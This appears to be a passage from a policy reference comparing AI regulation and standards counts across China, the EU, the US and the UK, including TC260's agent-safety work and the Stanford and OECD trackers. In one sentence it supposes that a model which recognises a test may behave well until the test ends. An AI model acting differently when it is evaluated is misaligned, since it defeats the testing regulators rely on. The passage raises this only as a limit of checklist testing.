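The 15th Five-Year Plan also belongs in a count of safety documents but not in a count of frontier-risk documents. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, reviews all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI. It found more on safety than in the previous plan, including a call to manage risk over the whole life of an AI system through monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only specific risks it found were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Concordia considers general language sensible in a document that has to last five years, which is fair.

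Work on standards has become more specific since TC260 set up a separate AI safety working group, WG9, in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Lab and used the first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published a few days later were more conventional:

- classifying and grading the risks of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
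- human-like interactive services
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Of these priorities, agents are the most likely to involve frontier risk. Concordia AI describes a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are near-term and operational, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

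The joint guidelines of May 2026 are similar. They ask developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and say users should keep the final decision. Their grade is borderline because the phrase "operational loss of control" could refer to an agent that evades its operator or to one that merely malfunctions.

### What the safety standards are for

Alex Colville of China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers had mistaken a shared vocabulary for shared concerns. His evidence was the final standard on generative AI services. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language the service supports, and to update it at least once a month. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and social stability.

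Colville also looked at sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard. A body involved in drafting the standard had helped to write them. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave stock answers about government policy. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3, named some programmes but also promoted the government's work. The samples aren't the official test bank, and one question to three chatbots is only an illustration, but the text of the standard is enough to show that China's compulsory pre-launch testing puts political content first.

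Ng had conceded much of this a year earlier, saying that the binding rules had so far focused on social stability and data security. But Ng argued that developers already have to register and assess their own services, so regulators worried about biological weapons could simply add that risk to the assessment.

This is plausible for misuse. A question bank can show whether a chatbot will explain how to make a toxin. It is much less suited to detecting loss of control, which appears in what an agent does over a long task. A model that recognises a test may also behave well until the test is over. Registration applies to services offered to the public, so it could miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. More than two years after Ng's talk, none of the documents in the table has added a compulsory test for either risk.

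Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, read the frameworks as evidence of growing concern. They agree that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and don't expect that to change. But they argue that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, since the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and the first version had already led to new standards. If they are right, its passages on weapons and loss of control are a preview of future requirements. The passages are closer to diplomacy if the main audience is foreign, which the official English translations and the release of version 3.0 shortly before talks between China and the United States give some reason to believe.

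Colville and the Carnegie researchers mostly describe different documents. Colville relies on a standard that developers must meet to launch a chatbot, while the Carnegie researchers rely on a voluntary framework. Each side can be right about the document they describe. In practice, they disagree about whether the standards will come to include the framework's concerns.

The evidence so far supports Colville's view. Sheehan and Singer point to labelling standards as an example of the framework turning into requirements, but those standards deal with synthetic content. They also note that, ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 began recruiting drafters for a risk-grading standard that could eventually cover severe risks. But the May 2024 draft left out the frontier risks that its predecessor had named. AI Safety in China reported that a CAICT safety report accepted loss of control as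 a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The CAICT report predates version 3.0 and the agent incidents of 2026, so the ranking may since have changed. The mandatory agent standard will be the best test of whether it has.

### Published tests and removed products

Companies' disclosures about their testing give a rough check on these documents. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 had some disclosure, but no result that it could match to a specific model.

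These figures are good evidence that Chinese developers rarely let outsiders see how they test, but weak evidence about how much they test, since companies could test privately. Any of the 857 models that powers a registered public chatbot should have gone through the state's question-bank test, but the count includes those results only if someone publishes them. The total also gives a minor release from 2021 the same weight as a leading model from 2026, and a published safety result may not be about frontier risk.

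AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, a set of international pledges on frontier AI safety, had fulfilled them. It also described compliance outside China as patchy.

The removal of over 3,500 non-compliant AI products seems to point the other way, and Tse cited it in August 2025 as a sign that China takes AI safety seriously. It shows that regulators enforce their rules on a large scale, but without the number of products they checked, we can't calculate a compliance rate. The figure also can't be compared with SemiAnalysis's 857, because one model can power hundreds of apps. It is even weaker evidence about frontier risk. No binding AI rule in force at the time required a frontier-risk test, so none of those products can have been removed for failing one.

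## Comparing China's totals with those of other jurisdictions

China can rank near the top or near the bottom of an international comparison, depending on what is counted. By Stanford's count, China passed one AI-related law between 2016 and 2025, while the United States passed 25. But China had issued 30 national AI standards by September 2025, twice as many as the European standards committee for AI had published by June of that year. At the end of 2025, the EU was ahead of both China and the US federal government on binding duties to deal with frontier risk.

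### The argument the counts serve

Tse wrote the August 2025 op-ed to rebut an argument he called widespread in US policy and tech circles, that China doesn't care about AI safety, so regulation would only slow the US down and make it lose the race. Besides the half-year standards claim, his list of Chinese actions includes a Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks, and a doubling of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety within a year. Tse also quoted Ding Xuexiang, China's top technology official, who said at Davos that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence.

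A reader could conclude from this that China is active on AI safety, and also that it does more than the US. Tse only needs to show that China is active, because the people he is answering assume that it does next to nothing. The title, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, also hints that China does more than the US.

The standards figure is some evidence that China is active on AI, since its government has issued dozens of AI standards. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it covers standards of every kind. It doesn't show that China does more than the US, because it compares China only with its own past. Comparing the two countries would require a count for each in the same unit.

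Even an accurate count wouldn't settle whether the US should regulate AI. A sceptic could accept that China is actively making AI policy but argue that its binding rules are no model for the US because they mostly regulate content.

### What the trackers count

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts the AI-related laws that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025. The US leads with 25, followed by South Korea with 17. The UK has six. China has one, as do India, Canada and Argentina. The chart lists only countries, so the EU has no entry even though it is a G20 member. The EU AI Act is therefore not counted in any country's total, although a 2025 Italian law that complements it is counted in Italy's.

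Stanford HAI counts enacted laws, using data from the tracker Digital Policy Alert. The tracker uses an automated browser to search legislative websites for AI-related terms in the local language. A language model then sorts the results into types, such as primary legislation, secondary regulation and strategy documents, and Stanford HAI staff check the final list by hand.

Stanford HAI doesn't specify how it treats Chinese departmental rules, but it counts only one AI law for China. Four of China's six binding AI rules were in force by the end of 2025, so the count must leave out at least three of them and probably leaves out all four. The one law is most likely the Cybersecurity Law, which gained an article on AI in October 2025. If so, China's total comes entirely from an article that no company can violate and excludes the rules that companies have to follow. The total is low mainly because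 Chinese agencies write most of the country's AI rules, and Stanford HAI counts laws that legislatures pass.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the figures, warns that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. The figures can't be compared with the previous year's. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025), the previous edition covered 116 countries and territories and counted any national law that contained the term "artificial intelligence", so a country's total could change between the two editions even if its legislature passed no new laws.

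Stanford HAI counts US federal regulations separately, by searching the government's official journal for "artificial intelligence". It found 58 in 2025, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President. The total includes orders that remove AI rules, such as the January 2025 order that told agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under the Biden administration's AI policy, as well as an order on AI education for young people. The closest Chinese figure is Wang Changqing's "around 20" AI-related regulations since June 2025, which is similarly loose and covers about 15 months. The US is ahead on this measure too, but a keyword search also includes documents that barely concern AI.

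Digital Policy Alert's database includes Chinese ministry rules. It lists the 2026 ethics review measures as a national measure by the executive branch, but it also has a second entry with the same date and lead ministry and nearly the same title, which looks like a duplicate. The companion rule also has repeated entries, so a total taken from this database would overstate the number of Chinese rules, whereas the AI Index leaves most of these rules out.

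The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a much wider unit, the policy initiative. Its online database, *GAIIN*, covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. KrASIA's *US, EU, and China split on AI oversight* reported in September 2025 that OECD data showed over 1,300 AI policies worldwide, 30% more than in 2022. China's entries include the 2017 AI plan, the 14th Five-Year Plan and a national committee on AI governance. A departmental rule would presumably count as one initiative, the same as a committee.

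The OECD's database is useful for finding documents but is a poor basis for ranking countries. Its totals by country would partly reflect how thoroughly governments report. For example, a national contact point submitted the OECD entry *Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* (2025). *Countries Reporting the Most Initiatives to the OECD*, an analysis of 2022 data, found that many governments hadn't listed international AI projects they took part in. Its companion table, *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, excludes duplicate entries, including a second copy of Argentina's national AI plan.

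### One law or several

The labelling of AI-generated content shows how much the choice of unit matters. In the EU, a single article of the AI Act, Article 50, requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it. It also requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. China covers the same subjects in four documents: the deep synthesis provisions, the labelling measures, the mandatory labelling standard and the rule on AI companions, which includes a disclosure duty.

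China and the EU deliberately chose different formats for their AI rules. The Legal 500 describes China's approach as "small-incision" legislation, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each technology or risk as it emerges. The EU put its bans on certain uses, its requirements for high-risk systems, its transparency duties and its rules for general-purpose models into one regulation. If the EU had passed these as separate laws, it would have four laws instead of one, but companies would have the same duties.

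China's AI rules and the EU's AI Act only partly cover the same subjects, so a fair comparison has to be made subject by subject. China's rule on recommendation algorithms corresponds mostly to the EU's Digital Services Act, which a count of AI laws would leave out. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, while China's ethics review measures apply to universities and research institutes.

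Most AI laws in the United States come from the states, so a count of national laws leaves them out. According to Stanford HAI, 150 state AI bills became law in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020, and California alone has passed 62 since 2016. State legislators introduce over a thousand AI bills a year. Counting all of these would put the US far ahead of every other jurisdiction, but most of them fail.

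US states regulate some of the same things as Chinese ministries. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users are talking to AI, have safety protocols for suicidal users and add safeguards for minors. China's rule on AI companions covers all three subjects. Only the Chinese rule appears in a national comparison, because SB 243 is a state law.

State laws can also have different aims. Montana's Right to Compute Act limits the government's power to restrict the use of AI, and it counts as one AI law, just like California's.

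### How the ranking changes

The table compares the four jurisdictions by several units. The row on binding rules uses this reference's definition of an AI-specific regulation.

| What is counted | China | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI-related laws passed, 2016–25 | 1 | No entry | 25 | 6 |
| Binding rules written for AI, in force at the end of 2025 | 4 | 1 | No matching count | No matching count |
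| AI-related regulations, loosely counted | Around 20 from June 2025 to September 2026 | No matching count | 58 in 2025 | No matching count |
| Binding duties on frontier risk, enacted by the end of 2025 | None | Yes | None federally, but some in states such as California | None |
| Regulator's approval needed to launch a public chatbot, end of 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |

The US has passed the most AI laws. China has more binding rules than the EU but fewer duties on frontier risk. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models, to assess and reduce those risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. SB 53 may not last, because a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge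 state AI laws in court.

China has no comparable duty, but it has the strictest control over launches because it requires approval for public chatbots, while the EU and California rely on assessment and disclosure. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the generative AI measures exclude research, development and internal use, so the approval process doesn't cover every model.

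China does more than the US to control which chatbots reach the public, but at the end of 2025 neither national government had imposed a binding duty on frontier risk, the subject closest to Tse's argument.

### Standards in Europe, the United States and Britain

Standards need a separate comparison because their legal effect differs between countries. The World Internet Conference's *Global AI Standards Development Report* (2025) describes how the EU, the US, the UK and China each approach AI standards. According to SESEC's *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025*, CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, and the International AI Governance Association produced the report jointly. It is partly a Chinese state body's view of its counterparts, but its European figures come from the European committee's catalogue.

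In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas to support the AI Act. The World Internet Conference report found that their joint AI committee had published 15 standards by June 2025, including 12 adopted from the international bodies ISO and IEC and three European originals.

China's 30 standards outnumber the 15 European ones, but a European standard can have much more legal force. If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the matching requirement of the AI Act. The conference report calls this quasi-mandatory. A recommended Chinese standard on AI earphones has no such effect. However, not all 15 European standards are harmonised, since a standard gains that status only when the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

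The US has no equivalent total. Private organisations write most American standards by consensus, and companies choose whether to use them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, coordinates the work and publishes voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2025 it began a pilot to speed up standard-setting by preparing early "zero drafts". A low US count would mostly reflect this division of labour, so the comparison that would help Tse most, between national standards, is one of the hardest to make.

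Britain concentrates on international standards and then adopts them at home. In January 2024, its national standards body published ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, as a British standard. China has also revised its rules to adopt international standards faster. The same text can therefore appear in an international total and in several national ones, and adding those totals would count it more than once.

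The conference report also found that standards on technical performance move faster than standards on safety and governance, partly because countries take longer to agree on how to govern AI. If that is right, a fast-rising total is likely to contain relatively few safety standards.

### The 78 international standards

SAMR's November 2026 figure of 78 international AI standards counts those whose development China has led. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 Chinese technical bodies worked on them.

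SAMR didn't define "led". In ISO and IEC, a country leads a standard when its national body proposes the project and usually supplies the expert who runs the drafting. Other members must vote to start the project, can demand changes and must approve the final text. Leading gives a country influence over the subject and the first draft, but not control of the outcome. The finished standard is voluntary everywhere, including China, unless a government makes it binding.

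Some of the 78 may also be unfinished, since "led the development" doesn't mean a standard was completed. The ISO/IEC committee on AI had published 37 standards in total by August 2025, according to the World Internet Conference report. China is unlikely to have led 29 general standards there alone, so the figure probably includes unfinished projects or work in other organisations. An obvious candidate is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that had more than 120 AI standards by April 2025.

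Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024) reported that, under the 2024 standardization guidelines, China aimed to participate in forming more than 20 international AI standards by 2026, a weaker goal than leading them. Leading 78 would far exceed that target, but the target covered about two years and SAMR gave no starting date for its count of 78.

The item most relevant to safety is a guideline that China developed with several other countries on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and model poisoning. SAMR described it as the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. A proposal becomes a standard only after other countries vote to approve it.
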